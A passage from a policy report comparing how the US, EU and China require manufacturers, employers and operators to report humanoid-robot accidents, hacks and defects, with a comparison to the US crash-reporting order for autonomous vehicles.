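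The commission may also have fewer people to read reports. It had about 545 employees in the 2024 financial year, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*. Its 2027 budget request is for 459 and proposes moving its work into the health department. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) and more than 130 other groups and stakeholders asked Congress to reject the restructuring and the cuts. Former staff fear that the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. The commission disputes this, and in October 2026 it publicised its inspector general's finding that management had improved. Better management would help, but the commission would still need engineers who can check a maker's explanation when people complain about a walking, remotely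 updated robot.

### Limits on foreign robots

The federal government has addressed humanoids more directly as a security risk. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises devices that use radio, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. New models on the list generally cannot get the authorisation they need to be sold in the United States.

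The category includes humanoids, robot dogs and other mobile ground robots with networked sensors, but not fixed factory arms or medical devices. "Foreign-made" covers robots from allied countries as well as China, and can include a robot assembled in the United States. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of components, rising to 75% in 2029. Models the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale, and owners can keep using them.

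The restriction concerns only security. The FCC (2026) cites dependence on foreign supply chains, surveillance and the possibility that someone could take control of the robots remotely in its fact sheet, which lists no duty to report malfunctions. A foreign maker can seek an exemption from the Pentagon, but the disclosures Cleary describes cover ownership, suppliers and plans to move production to the United States, so the maker could provide them without revealing how often its robots malfunction.

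Two proposals in Congress share the name GUARD Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) would give security agencies a year to assess humanoids and robot dogs from companies tied to China and other "countries of concern". If the agencies reached no decision, the FCC would have to add all of these robots to its list. The bill was still in committee in September, according to PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026*. The FCC's action in July had already gone further by covering every foreign country. The other proposal is a section of the annual defence bill, which the House passed on 22 July. The section would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to foreign adversaries, the South China Morning Post reports.

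The defence provision limits what the Pentagon may acquire and use, but does not set up a system for reporting accidents. The standalone bill would require reports only from security agencies to Congress, explaining their decisions about security risk. Its definition is also a poor model for a safety law, because it covers only robots that move on two or four jointed limbs. It would exclude a humanoid torso on wheels, which could injure someone just as easily.

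## What must be reported in the European Union when a robot fails?

The European Union has no reporting duty written for humanoids either, but several of its general laws can apply to them at once. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists at least five sets of rules for a consumer robot. Four of these contain reporting duties, while the fifth, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. Employers have a separate reporting duty under national law. A company may have to file several reports or none after a single fall.

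### Accidents with consumer products

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied since 13 December 2024. Under Article 20, a manufacturer must report an accident caused by its product if someone died or suffered serious effects on their health or safety, whether permanent or temporary. It must notify the authorities of the country where the accident happened "without undue delay" after learning of the accident. The regulation sets no deadline in hours or days.

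Article 20 has a much simpler reporting trigger than the American consumer-product law. The maker must report even one serious injury, without first deciding whether the robot is defective or the risk unreasonable. But Article 20 does not cover near misses, so the maker need not file an accident notice if a robot falls and hurts no one.

The manufacturer files a notice through the Safety Business Gateway, a European Commission website that passes it to the national authority. The notice must include the product's type and identification number and, if known, the circumstances of the accident. The manufacturer does not have to report the software version or whether a person was controlling the robot, although the authority can ask for more information.

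Only businesses can file there. Householders may complain to the maker or use a separate consumer form, but they don't have to. Importers and distributors that know of an accident must tell the manufacturer, which then files the notice or instructs one of them to file it. A firm that rents robots to households is probably a distributor, because the definition includes supplying a product for use. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the product must have a "responsible person", a company inside the EU that must make sure the notice is filed. Since most humanoid makers are Chinese, this company will often be the one that files.

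Article 20 leaves room for argument about whether a manufacturer must report an accident involving operator error. One paragraph covers accidents "caused by a product", and the next covers occurrences "associated with the use of a product". If a robot kicked a child, the manufacturer could cite the first phrase and blame the attendant, while the authority could cite the second. The authority's reading seems better because the second phrase is in the paragraph that explains what the manufacturer must report.

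It is again unclear whether the regulation covers robots in museums and shopping centres, because it applies to products that are intended for consumers or that consumers are likely to use, including as part of a service. A visitor who shakes a robot's hand is arguably using it, but a child who watches it do a spinning kick probably is not. If the maker also sells the model to households, the reporting duty probably applies anyway, since the injured person can be any "individual", not just the user.

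### Does the accident duty cover machinery?

EU law treats most humanoid robots as machinery. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that the law defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a drive system and is joined for a specific application. Robots will normally meet this definition. The new Machinery Regulation also covers machines that lack only the software for their intended application, which weakens the objection that a general-purpose robot has no specific application.

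The EU regulates machinery safety in a separate law, and most of the General Product Safety Regulation does not apply to products covered by such laws. Article 2 lists the excluded parts. They include Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the manufacturer's general duties, such as reporting a dangerous product, but not Section 2, which contains the duty to report accidents (Article 20). That duty therefore covers a humanoid sold to consumers even though the humanoid is machinery. European Commission training slides state the same conclusion.

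A maker could still argue that the regulation does not apply, citing the opening words of Article 2, which limit it to cases where no specific EU provision has the same objective. That argument is weak today because machinery law does not require accidents to be reported. It could become stronger in 2028, when the Commission is due to add duties on AI incidents to machinery law.

Enforcement of the reporting duty may be weak. The list in Article 2 also excludes the regulation's final chapter, which appears to include its article on penalties, so a country might need a separate basis in its own law to fine a robot maker for failing to report an accident.

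A humanoid that only factories buy is outside Article 20 unless consumers are likely to use it.

### Machines that present a risk

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). EUROGIP is a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe. (Osborne Clarke gives 14 January, the date in the original text before a correction.)

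A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine it has sold does not comply with the new regulation must correct the problem immediately. If the machine also presents a risk to health or safety, the manufacturer must immediately inform the authorities of every member state where it supplied the machine, describing the non-compliance and what it has done about it. Importers and distributors have similar duties. The regulation covers both factory and home machines.

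If engineers found on a test bench that an update made a model fail to detect low glass tables, the maker would have to send the authorities a defect notice under the Machinery Regulation. It would not owe an accident notice under Article 20 of the General Product Safety Regulation, because no accident would have happened. If the maker missed the fault and ten owners broke their wrists, it would owe ten accident notices and one defect notice for the model.

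The maker judges whether its own product complies, as with other defect notices. This is difficult for a legged robot while standards for balance and falls are unfinished. A maker with three reports of falls could say in good faith that legged robots sometimes fall and that its model complies.

The 2006 directive does not contain this duty. Until January, a narrower duty in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation partly fills the gap. The company responsible for a machine inside the EU must tell the authorities if it has reason to believe that the machine presents a risk.

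Some humanoids may fall outside machinery law. Mahler lists robots for amusement parks and artistic performances among the exclusions, along with certain household appliances. For performances, however, the legal text seems to exclude only machinery intended to move performers, such as a stage lift, so a dancing robot is probably still covered.

The exclusion for household appliances could matter more. It covers appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, so a robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is exempt from machinery law. A humanoid sold only for housework might be exempt too, but a model sold to both families and warehouses presumably would not be. The maker of an exempt humanoid would still have to report a risk, because the Radio Equipment Directive contains nearly the same duty, but the classification affects how the AI Act applies.

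### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises it. The provider of a humanoid's AI will normally be the robot's maker. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
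- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI and the incident. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. This limit falls to 10 days if someone died, and to 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for an infringement that harms people across several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

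The maker must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would suit humanoids well because a maker that can update its robots overnight could otherwise replace a faulty walking controller before anyone had examined it.

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). There seems to be no final version yet.

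The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

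Article 73 has no practical effect on robots for now. It is in a different chapter from the postponed rules and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed.

A second change matters more for humanoids than the delay. The AI Act lists regulated products in two sections of an annex. The Act applies in full to high-risk AI in Section A products, but only a few of its articles apply to AI in Section B products, and Article 73 is not one of them. The final text of the Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B. Article 73 will therefore not apply directly to the product-safety AI of most humanoids, even after August 2028.

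The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 73 of the AI Act, among other provisions, and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. It could copy Article 73's three reporting deadlines or set looser ones. The requirements will go into an annex on designing and building safe machines, which is an odd place for a company's duty to report accidents that happen years after the sale.

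The new requirements may also exclude some robots that use AI. An AI system is high-risk by this route only if it is a safety component or a regulated product itself, and the product needs a safety check by an outside body. The Omnibus counts a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, which presumably includes a neural network that keeps a 66 kg robot upright. It is less certain that such a robot would need the outside check. Machinery law requires one for systems that, in Mahler's description, perform a safety function and have learning capabilities. A maker could argue that its robot doesn't need the check because the network stopped learning before the robot left the factory.

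Article 73 could still reach some humanoids directly:

- Toys remain in Section A, so a small humanoid for children could be covered from August 2028 if toy law requires an outside check of it.
- Radio equipment also remains in Section A, which could bring in a humanoid that counts as a household appliance. But the Omnibus says that an outside check required only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, does not make a product high-risk. Most household humanoids would probably escape.
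- A robot that recognises visitors' emotions could be high-risk because of that use from December 2027. The duty would concern the emotion-recognition system, so a fall caused by the walking controller would probably not count.

Robots whose AI is already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless the design changes significantly. Makers and authorities may well disagree about whether a new, remotely installed walking controller is a significant change.

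### Hacked robots

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements, including practically every humanoid that connects to a network or another device. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026 and also covers robots sold before then.

The manufacturer has to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that a vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is "severe" if it affects or could affect the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. It is also severe if it has led or could lead to malicious code in the product or a user's systems.

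European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event.
2. It sends a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.
3. It sends a final report. For an exploited vulnerability, this is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

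The early warning need only indicate that there is a reportable event and name the member states where the product is available.

Manufacturers submit all three reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports go to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. A manufacturer with no EU establishment reports to the CSIRT in its authorised representative's country or, if it has no representative, in its importer's country. The CSIRT that receives the report passes it to the CSIRTs in other countries where the robot is sold, though it can delay this on justified cybersecurity grounds. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

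The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act can apply even when nobody is hurt. If an attacker uses a flaw in a shop robot's wireless link to make it wave at customers, the maker must report the flaw within a day. The Act doesn't require a report if the robot breaks a customer's foot because its software misjudged a step. A break-in at the maker's update server could count as a severe incident even before any robot has installed the altered software.

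Some cases are less clear. If a researcher finds a flaw and tells only the maker, the maker does not have to report it, because nobody has used it maliciously. An attacker who logs in with a technician's stolen password may not have exploited a flaw in the robot, but the incident could still be severe because the attacker gains control of important functions. A frozen video link is an ordinary malfunction if the Wi-Fi was weak, but it may be a security incident if somebody jammed the signal. The maker may need the robot's logs to tell the difference.

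Osborne Clarke puts the maximum fine under the Act at 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, but the article on penalties does not apply until December 2027. The reporting duty will therefore apply for 15 months before the Act's own fines do.

### Injuries at work

A 1989 EU directive requires employers to keep a list of accidents that leave a worker unfit for work for more than three working days. Employers must also report accidents to the authorities, but each member state decides the details.

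In Germany, an employer must report an accident if it kills a worker or leaves the worker unfit for work for more than three days. Within three days of learning of the accident, the employer must send the report to the statutory accident insurer for the industry, usually with a copy to the state workplace safety authority. The current rule dates from 1997.

A German employer would have to report the warehouse worker's broken foot within three days, because the worker was off work for six weeks, but an American employer would not have to call OSHA about it. The German form has space for a description of the accident, including any machines involved, but no dedicated field for the robot's software version. The accident-reporting rule also does not require the employer to tell the manufacturer.

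German accident insurance also covers some people who are not ordinary employees, including kindergarten children and domestic workers. If a robot had kicked a five-year-old on a kindergarten trip to a German museum, the kindergarten would have had to report the injury to its insurer. If a family's humanoid injured their cleaner, the family might also have to report it, although the 1989 directive excludes domestic servants. Other member states may treat both cases differently.

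### One household humanoid, five reports

Suppose a family in Munich owns a humanoid robot. Its Chinese maker also sells the model to hotels in several EU countries, so the robot counts as machinery rather than a household appliance. In March 2027, an attacker uses a flaw in the remote-control service to walk the robot into the grandmother, who falls and breaks her hip.

The maker learns of both the attack and the injury at noon on Monday 8 March. Its early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act is due by noon on Tuesday, and its full notification by noon on Thursday. If it releases a fix on 15 March, the final report is due by 29 March.

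The maker's responsible person in the EU must also ensure that the German authorities receive an accident notice without undue delay. The flaw probably makes the robot non-compliant too, because machinery law requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious interference. The maker would then have to inform the authorities in every member state where it has sold the model. The table counts those notices as one report and compares this case with the same fall after a faulty software update.

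| Duty | Hacked robot | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 3 | 0 |
| Accident notice under the General Product Safety Regulation | 1 | 1 |
| Notice that the model presents a risk, under the Machinery Regulation | 1 | 1 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 0 | 0 |
| Workplace accident report | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 |

If the robot had missed the grandmother, there would be no accident to report, and the totals would be four and one. If it had injured a visiting carer who then missed a week of work, the carer's employer would have to file one more report in either case. If an attacker had watched the family through the robot's cameras, another report could be required, because EU data-protection law generally requires notice of a personal data breach within 72 hours. From August 2028, the new AI requirements in machinery law may require one more report for the injury.

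These counts apply when the maker knows what happened. If the family complained but the maker's engineers mistook the attack for a software bug, the maker would file two reports at first. The 24-hour reporting period would start only when somebody found the intruder in the logs.

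## What must be reported in China when a robot fails?

China makes most of the world's humanoids, but like the United States and the European Union, it relies on general laws to require reports of robot accidents. Anyone who makes, sells, rents out or repairs a dangerous consumer product must tell the market regulator within two working days. An employer must report a serious accident to local officials within an hour. The government plans to give every robot an identity code, which would help officials trace a robot that had hurt someone, but the plan does not appear to require anyone to report the injury.

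### Dangerous consumer products

The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the *Interim Provisions on Consumer Product Recall* (2019), which took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 8 requires a business to report a product that has "caused or may cause death, serious personal injury or major property loss", or that is under recall outside China. The article does not seem to have been revised since, but the regulator sometimes amends its rules in batches. An order of March 2025 changed 16 of them, so a company should check the current wording.

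The reporting trigger is broad, because "may cause" can cover a near miss or a fault that engineers find on a test bench. A business must report within two working days of the discovery and, unlike in the United States, gets no extra time to investigate. The regulator could reasonably demand a report even for one fall caused by a careless attendant, and look for the cause afterwards. A maker might object that the provisions are about defects, which they define as unreasonable dangers found throughout a batch, model or category, but Article 8 does not mention defects.

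The duty also covers repairers, who may be the first to notice a pattern. If a repair shop opens a household robot that has fallen downstairs and finds a swollen battery, it has two working days to report it. Article 8 contains no exemption for a business when another has already reported the same product. For an imported robot, the foreign maker's designated representative in China has the producer's duties. If there is no representative, the importer has them. Householders and hospitals may report a suspected defect to the regulator but don't have to.

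The condition about foreign recalls could affect Chinese exporters. Suppose a maker in Shenzhen sends a software fix to its robots in Germany after several owners break their wrists. If that counts as a recall, the maker must also report it in China, even if no owner in China has complained.

A business reports to the market regulator in its own province, which can slow the response to an accident. For example, a humanoid rented from a company in Zhejiang falls on a guest on Friday and breaks her hip. The company learns of this the same day and has until Tuesday to tell Zhejiang's regulator. If the maker is in Guangdong, Zhejiang's regulator has until Thursday to tell Guangdong's. If Guangdong's regulator immediately suspects a defect, it has three more working days to order the maker to investigate. The order could arrive 11 days after the accident, although the maker must act sooner if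 it hears of the accident directly.

Once an official investigation begins, the regulator can enter the premises of the maker and other businesses, copy records, and require those businesses to hand over products, special equipment and any materials it needs. These materials presumably include a robot's operating log, which the family of the girl kicked in Xiangyang requested for months without success.

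The provisions are much weaker on what a first report must contain and on penalties. They list the contents of a recall plan but not of an Article 8 report, so a company need not state the software version or whether a person was controlling the robot. If a company fails to report, the provincial regulator orders it to comply by a deadline and fines it only if it misses that deadline. The fine is between 10,000 and 30,000 yuan. The maximum is a little over $4,000, compared with the American cap of $17.15 million. A company that refuses a recall order can be fined far more, up to ten times its illegal income, under China's consumer protection law.

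Recall figures suggest that companies seldom report problems before officials investigate. China had 1,081 consumer product recalls in 2025, and official investigations prompted 970 of them, according to GMT8 Press' *Last year, our country implemented a total of 1081 consumer product recalls* (2026). Some of those investigations may have started with a company's own report, so the figures do not show how many companies ignore Article 8. Under the separate recall system for cars, companies initiated the recall of half the vehicles recalled in 2025, 李 (2026) reports in *一天召回近800万辆，都是新技术带来的安全缺陷*.

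### Robots in museums and shows

Article 8 applies only to consumer products, which the provisions define as products that consumers buy or use for the needs of daily life. It covers a small humanoid that a family buys online, but not a model that only car plants buy.

A museum's robot is harder to classify. The museum bought it for its exhibits, and a child who watches it dance is not using it in the ordinary sense, but the definition does not require the consumer to be the buyer. If the maker also sells the same model to families, the regulator could treat every unit as a consumer product, including the museum's. This reading seems sensible for a design fault, which would be just as dangerous in a home. It is less convincing for a fault in a kickboxing routine that the museum paid a developer to add, because families' robots do not have that routine.

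The same question arises for rented robots. The provisions expressly cover rental companies, and a robot that a family hires for a party is for daily life. If a shopping centre hires the same robot to attract customers, the rental company could argue that it supplied a business service. After the Linyi injury, the rental company said its robot could not stop promptly in the middle of a routine. Whether the company had to report this to the regulator may depend on who paid for the show.

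Even if the robot is a consumer product, the contractor running it may not have to report. The duty applies to producers and to businesses engaged in "selling, leasing, repairing and other activities" involving consumer products. As far as is known, Anda Chuangzhan, which ran the Xiangyang museum and employed the robot's operator, did not sell, lease or repair such products, so a regulator would have to rely on "other activities" to include it.

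The consumer protection law avoids some of these difficulties because it covers services as well as goods. Under Article 19, a business that discovers a dangerous defect in a service must immediately report it to the relevant authorities and tell consumers. A robot show without a barrier could be a defective service even if the robot worked perfectly. However, the business must first accept that its show was defective, and a museum with free entry might dispute that its visitors are consumers.

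Beijing's trial of approvals for robot performances differs in that it involves officials before the show. They could ask for a barrier, a trained attendant or a stop control that works mid-routine. But they would learn that an approved robot had kicked a child only if the organiser had to report it.

### Accidents at work

China's Work Safety Law requires people at the scene of an accident to tell the head of their organisation immediately. Under State Council regulations from 2007, the head then has one hour to report to the county's emergency-management department and any other responsible authority. In an emergency, workers can report directly to the authorities.

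The officials pass the report up, and each level of government has at most two hours to do so. How far the report goes depends on the severity of the accident, and meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough.

| Level | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss (yuan) | Report goes up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million | City |
| Relatively large | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million | Province |
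| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million | Central government |
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | Central government |

Nearly all humanoid accidents would be ordinary ones, and reports of them would normally go no higher than the city government. If robots of the same model seriously injured one worker in each of five cities, each city government would know about its own case, but the regulations would not require the five to share that information with each other. A battery fire in a warehouse full of robots could be reported to a higher level of government because of the cost of the damage, even if nobody was hurt.

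The lowest accident level has no clear minimum. Read literally, it covers any economic loss under 10 million yuan, so an employer would have an hour to report a robot that fell and broke a display case. Few employers are likely to read it that way. They have more reason to dispute whether minor injuries must be reported. Chinese practice has long counted an injury as serious only from 105 lost working days. A warehouse worker whose broken foot heals in six weeks would miss far fewer, so many employers would probably not report the injury as an accident.

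Another authority should still learn of the broken foot. Under the rules on work-injury insurance, the employer has 30 days to apply for official recognition of the injury, and if it doesn't, the worker or a relative has a year to do so. But social-insurance officials decide whether the injury happened at work, so they have no particular reason to ask whether the robot had installed an update the night before.

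A full accident report covers the organisation, the time and place, what happened, the casualties, the estimated loss and the measures taken. It has no required field for the robot's maker, model or software version. If the number of casualties changes within 30 days, the employer must send an update.

After a serious accident, the investigation may be more useful than the first report. The government, or a department it authorises, sets up a team to establish the cause and decide who was responsible, normally within 60 days. An investigation could give some victims at robot shows the trusted third party that the lawyer Luo Sikai said they lack. The regulations cover accidents in business activities and do not limit the victims to employees, and public institutions follow them by analogy. A spectator with a fractured skull would have a strong case for an investigation, but one with bruises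 probably would not.

Penalties are also much heavier than under the recall provisions. An organisation that conceals an accident or files a false report faces a fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan, and the people in charge can lose 60% to 100% of a year's income. A rental company that concealed a serious injury would therefore risk far heavier penalties from the emergency-management department than from the market regulator.

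China requires operators of "special equipment", which includes forklifts, lifts and large amusement rides, to report accidents to the officials who supervise that equipment. Humanoids do not appear to be on the list of special equipment, so an injury caused by a humanoid could come under different rules from one caused by a forklift in the same warehouse.

### One code per robot

On 5 November 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures on identification codes for robots and invited comments until 5 December. The aim is a uniform "identity card" to support production standards and safety governance, 每日经济新闻 (2026) reports. The draft covers industrial, service and special-purpose robots as well as humanoids, according to IT之家, so a borderline design such as a torso on wheels does not have to be classified as a humanoid to be covered.

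中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) summarises how the system would work:

1. The manufacturer applies for codes on a central platform. It can normally request no more than three times its previous year's output, though it can ask for more with evidence of production.
2. It gives each robot a unique code before the robot leaves the factory. The code must be stored digitally and also marked on the robot in forms that people and machines can read, and nobody may be able to alter or erase it.
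3. Within 20 working days of assigning the code, it registers the code on the platform and answers for the accuracy of the information.

Manufacturers would register their own serial numbers for robots sold before the measures take effect. The platform would cancel any code that a manufacturer obtained in one year but had not registered by 31 January of the next year.

中财网's summary mentions no duty to report an accident or a fault. All the deadlines in it concern making and registering the robot. A manufacturer could apparently comply in full by registering a robot, without ever telling the platform that the robot later injured someone.

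The codes could still make other reports more useful. An employer or hospital could identify the exact robot by copying its code into their records. No current accident form in China seems to require this. Registrations would also give a more reliable count of each model than market researchers' shipment estimates, but they would not show how many hours the robots work.

A permanent code also can't show which software a robot was running. Investigators would need the manufacturer's update history to find out whether two robots that fell were running the same walking controller.

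The draft requires manufacturers to follow GB/T 48541-2026, a national standard for the codes. "GB/T" marks a voluntary standard, but IT之家 explains that such a standard becomes binding in practice when a government rule refers to it. GB/T 48541-2026 was still open for comment in November, so the details of both documents could change.

### The lifecycle platform

The draft builds on an existing system for humanoids. In May 2026, a standards committee under the ministry launched a platform in Beijing to track each humanoid from production to recycling. By early June, the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models from more than 100 companies, according to 经济参考报's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026). That is a large share of the roughly 40,000 humanoids Chinese companies had built by the end of June. Unitree had connected all its robots to the platform.

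CGTN (2026) calls the code a 29-digit number. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) lists 29 characters: two for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot. The code in the November draft has different parts: the manufacturer, the product description, the sequence number and "other" information. It is not yet clear whether robots with the older code will need a new one.

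According to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026), anyone who meets a robot in the street can scan its code with a phone and see the manufacturer, model and production date. In Xiangyang, the maker's name became public only after nine months. With such a code, a parent or nurse could have found it the same afternoon.

A standard published with the platform also covers what happens after the sale. Every humanoid sold or used in China should be on the register. A repairer who replaces a key part must have authorisation, link the part to the robot's code and test the robot again. Stored data must be erased before the robot is recycled. The published descriptions of the standard do not include a duty to record a fall, although a good repair history could help an investigator notice that a robot fell a day after getting a new ankle motor.

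Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, justifies the system by arguing that without a trustworthy, real-time chain of data, it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user operated the robot wrongly or the product was defective. The Xiangyang case supports his argument, since outsiders could not check the museum's explanation without the robot's log.

However, the argument supports requiring more than the platform is known to provide. An identity code establishes which robot kicked the child, and a repair history may show that its parts were in order. Neither shows what the cameras detected, what command the operator sent or what the walking controller did next. Investigators need an event recorder and access to its data to establish those facts. They also need some assurance that the company holding the data has not changed it, since both the manufacturer and the operator have an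 interest in the outcome.

The platform could develop in this direction. Fan Bin, an official in the ministry's science and technology department, said the next steps would include using the codes more where robots work and setting more detailed standards for managing them. Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu, Ningbo and other cities, along with more than 30 leading companies, have signed up to promote the system. A city that wanted accident reports could ask organisers to include the robot's code, and would not need to build its own register.

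### National standards

China announced its first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements for areas including the robot's body, system architecture, perception and decision-making, according to 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). The sixth covers simulation platforms that test robots under repeatable conditions.

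All six standards are probably voluntary. China generally reserves mandatory national standards for matters such as health, safety and security, while these mostly describe how a humanoid is built and how well it performs. 央视网's outline doesn't mention an event log, though the standard on system architecture could include one. Even then, a voluntary standard that called for a log would not oblige a manufacturer to show it to anyone.

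In August 2026 the ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including ones for safety governance and unique identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A common format for event logs would fit well among them, because it would let investigators compare robots from different makers.

The proposal defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and capabilities that can "autonomously perform complex tasks". If a reporting rule borrowed this definition, a rental company could argue that it excludes a robot that follows a fixed dance routine or one that an attendant steers by remote control. Most of the publicly known injuries from humanoids in China involved these kinds of robot.

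## How does crash reporting for autonomous vehicles work?

Autonomous vehicles share many of the features that make humanoid failures hard to investigate. They run learned software, their makers update them remotely, and remote staff sometimes guide them. But in several countries their makers already have to report individual crashes, often before anyone knows whether there is a defect. The United States publishes the most data from these reports.

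### The American order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and technology companies to report crashes that involved automation. The order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), relies on a federal law that lets the agency "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports", so NHTSA did not need a new statute or a lengthy rulemaking.

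The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), including carmakers, robotaxi operators, and suppliers such as Bosch, Nvidia and Qualcomm. A start-up does not have to report until NHTSA adds it to the list, and private owners never have to. The order does not apply to humanoid makers because it covers vehicles developed mainly for public roads. Even a robot that delivers parcels on foot would not count.

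The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed but requires a person to watch the road throughout. In both cases, a crash counts if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash by showing that the software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact.

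The current deadlines come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025:

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | 5 days | No report |
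| Only property damage, over $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

Any crash in which an autonomous vehicle strikes a pedestrian requires a report within five days, even if the pedestrian is unhurt.

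The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, a term the order defines broadly. A customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story is enough, and the company must report an alleged crash even if it has not verified it. If a similar rule had applied to humanoids in China, Unitree would have had to report the kick at the Xiangyang museum within days of the first newspaper story that identified its robot, or sooner if it had heard about the injury earlier.

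The company identifies the vehicle and the type of automation on the form. It also gives the software version, the road conditions, what the vehicle was doing before the crash, the worst injury alleged and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The form has space for a narrative, though companies may ask NHTSA to keep this and two other fields confidential. If a company learns something materially new about a serious crash, it must update its report the following month.

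A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. That cap is roughly eight times the maximum penalty for failing to report a dangerous consumer product.

### What changed in 2025

The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also dropped the requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which the only listed consequence was a towed vehicle, and ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report and most duplicate reports of the same crash. NHTSA expects companies to spend about 19,000 hours a year on reporting, down from about 31,000 under the previous version. It estimates that each report takes about two hours of work by engineers, managers and a lawyer.

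In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the exemptions and argued that the new version did little about companies that under-report. AAMVA, the association of state vehicle administrators, also wants the order to continue, and calls it NHTSA's primary structured way of getting timely, mandatory data on how these systems perform on the road.

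NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, and it has worked that way. On 6 May 2026 the agency opened an investigation of the robotaxi developer Avride after crashes in Texas. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the agency had reviewed video footage and Avride's own reports under the order. The crashes, any one of which might have looked like bad luck, involved changing lanes, reacting to vehicles ahead and reacting to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

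The order does not cover near misses. Some commenters asked NHTSA to add them in 2026, but the agency refused because of the extra work for companies. It also found that reports of minor scrapes had seldom given it anything to act on. That experience is relevant to humanoids, which fall often, but may not fully apply to them. A fall probably reveals more about a robot's walking controller than a scraped bumper reveals about a car, because the same fall could badly hurt someone standing nearby.

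### Is the order still in force?

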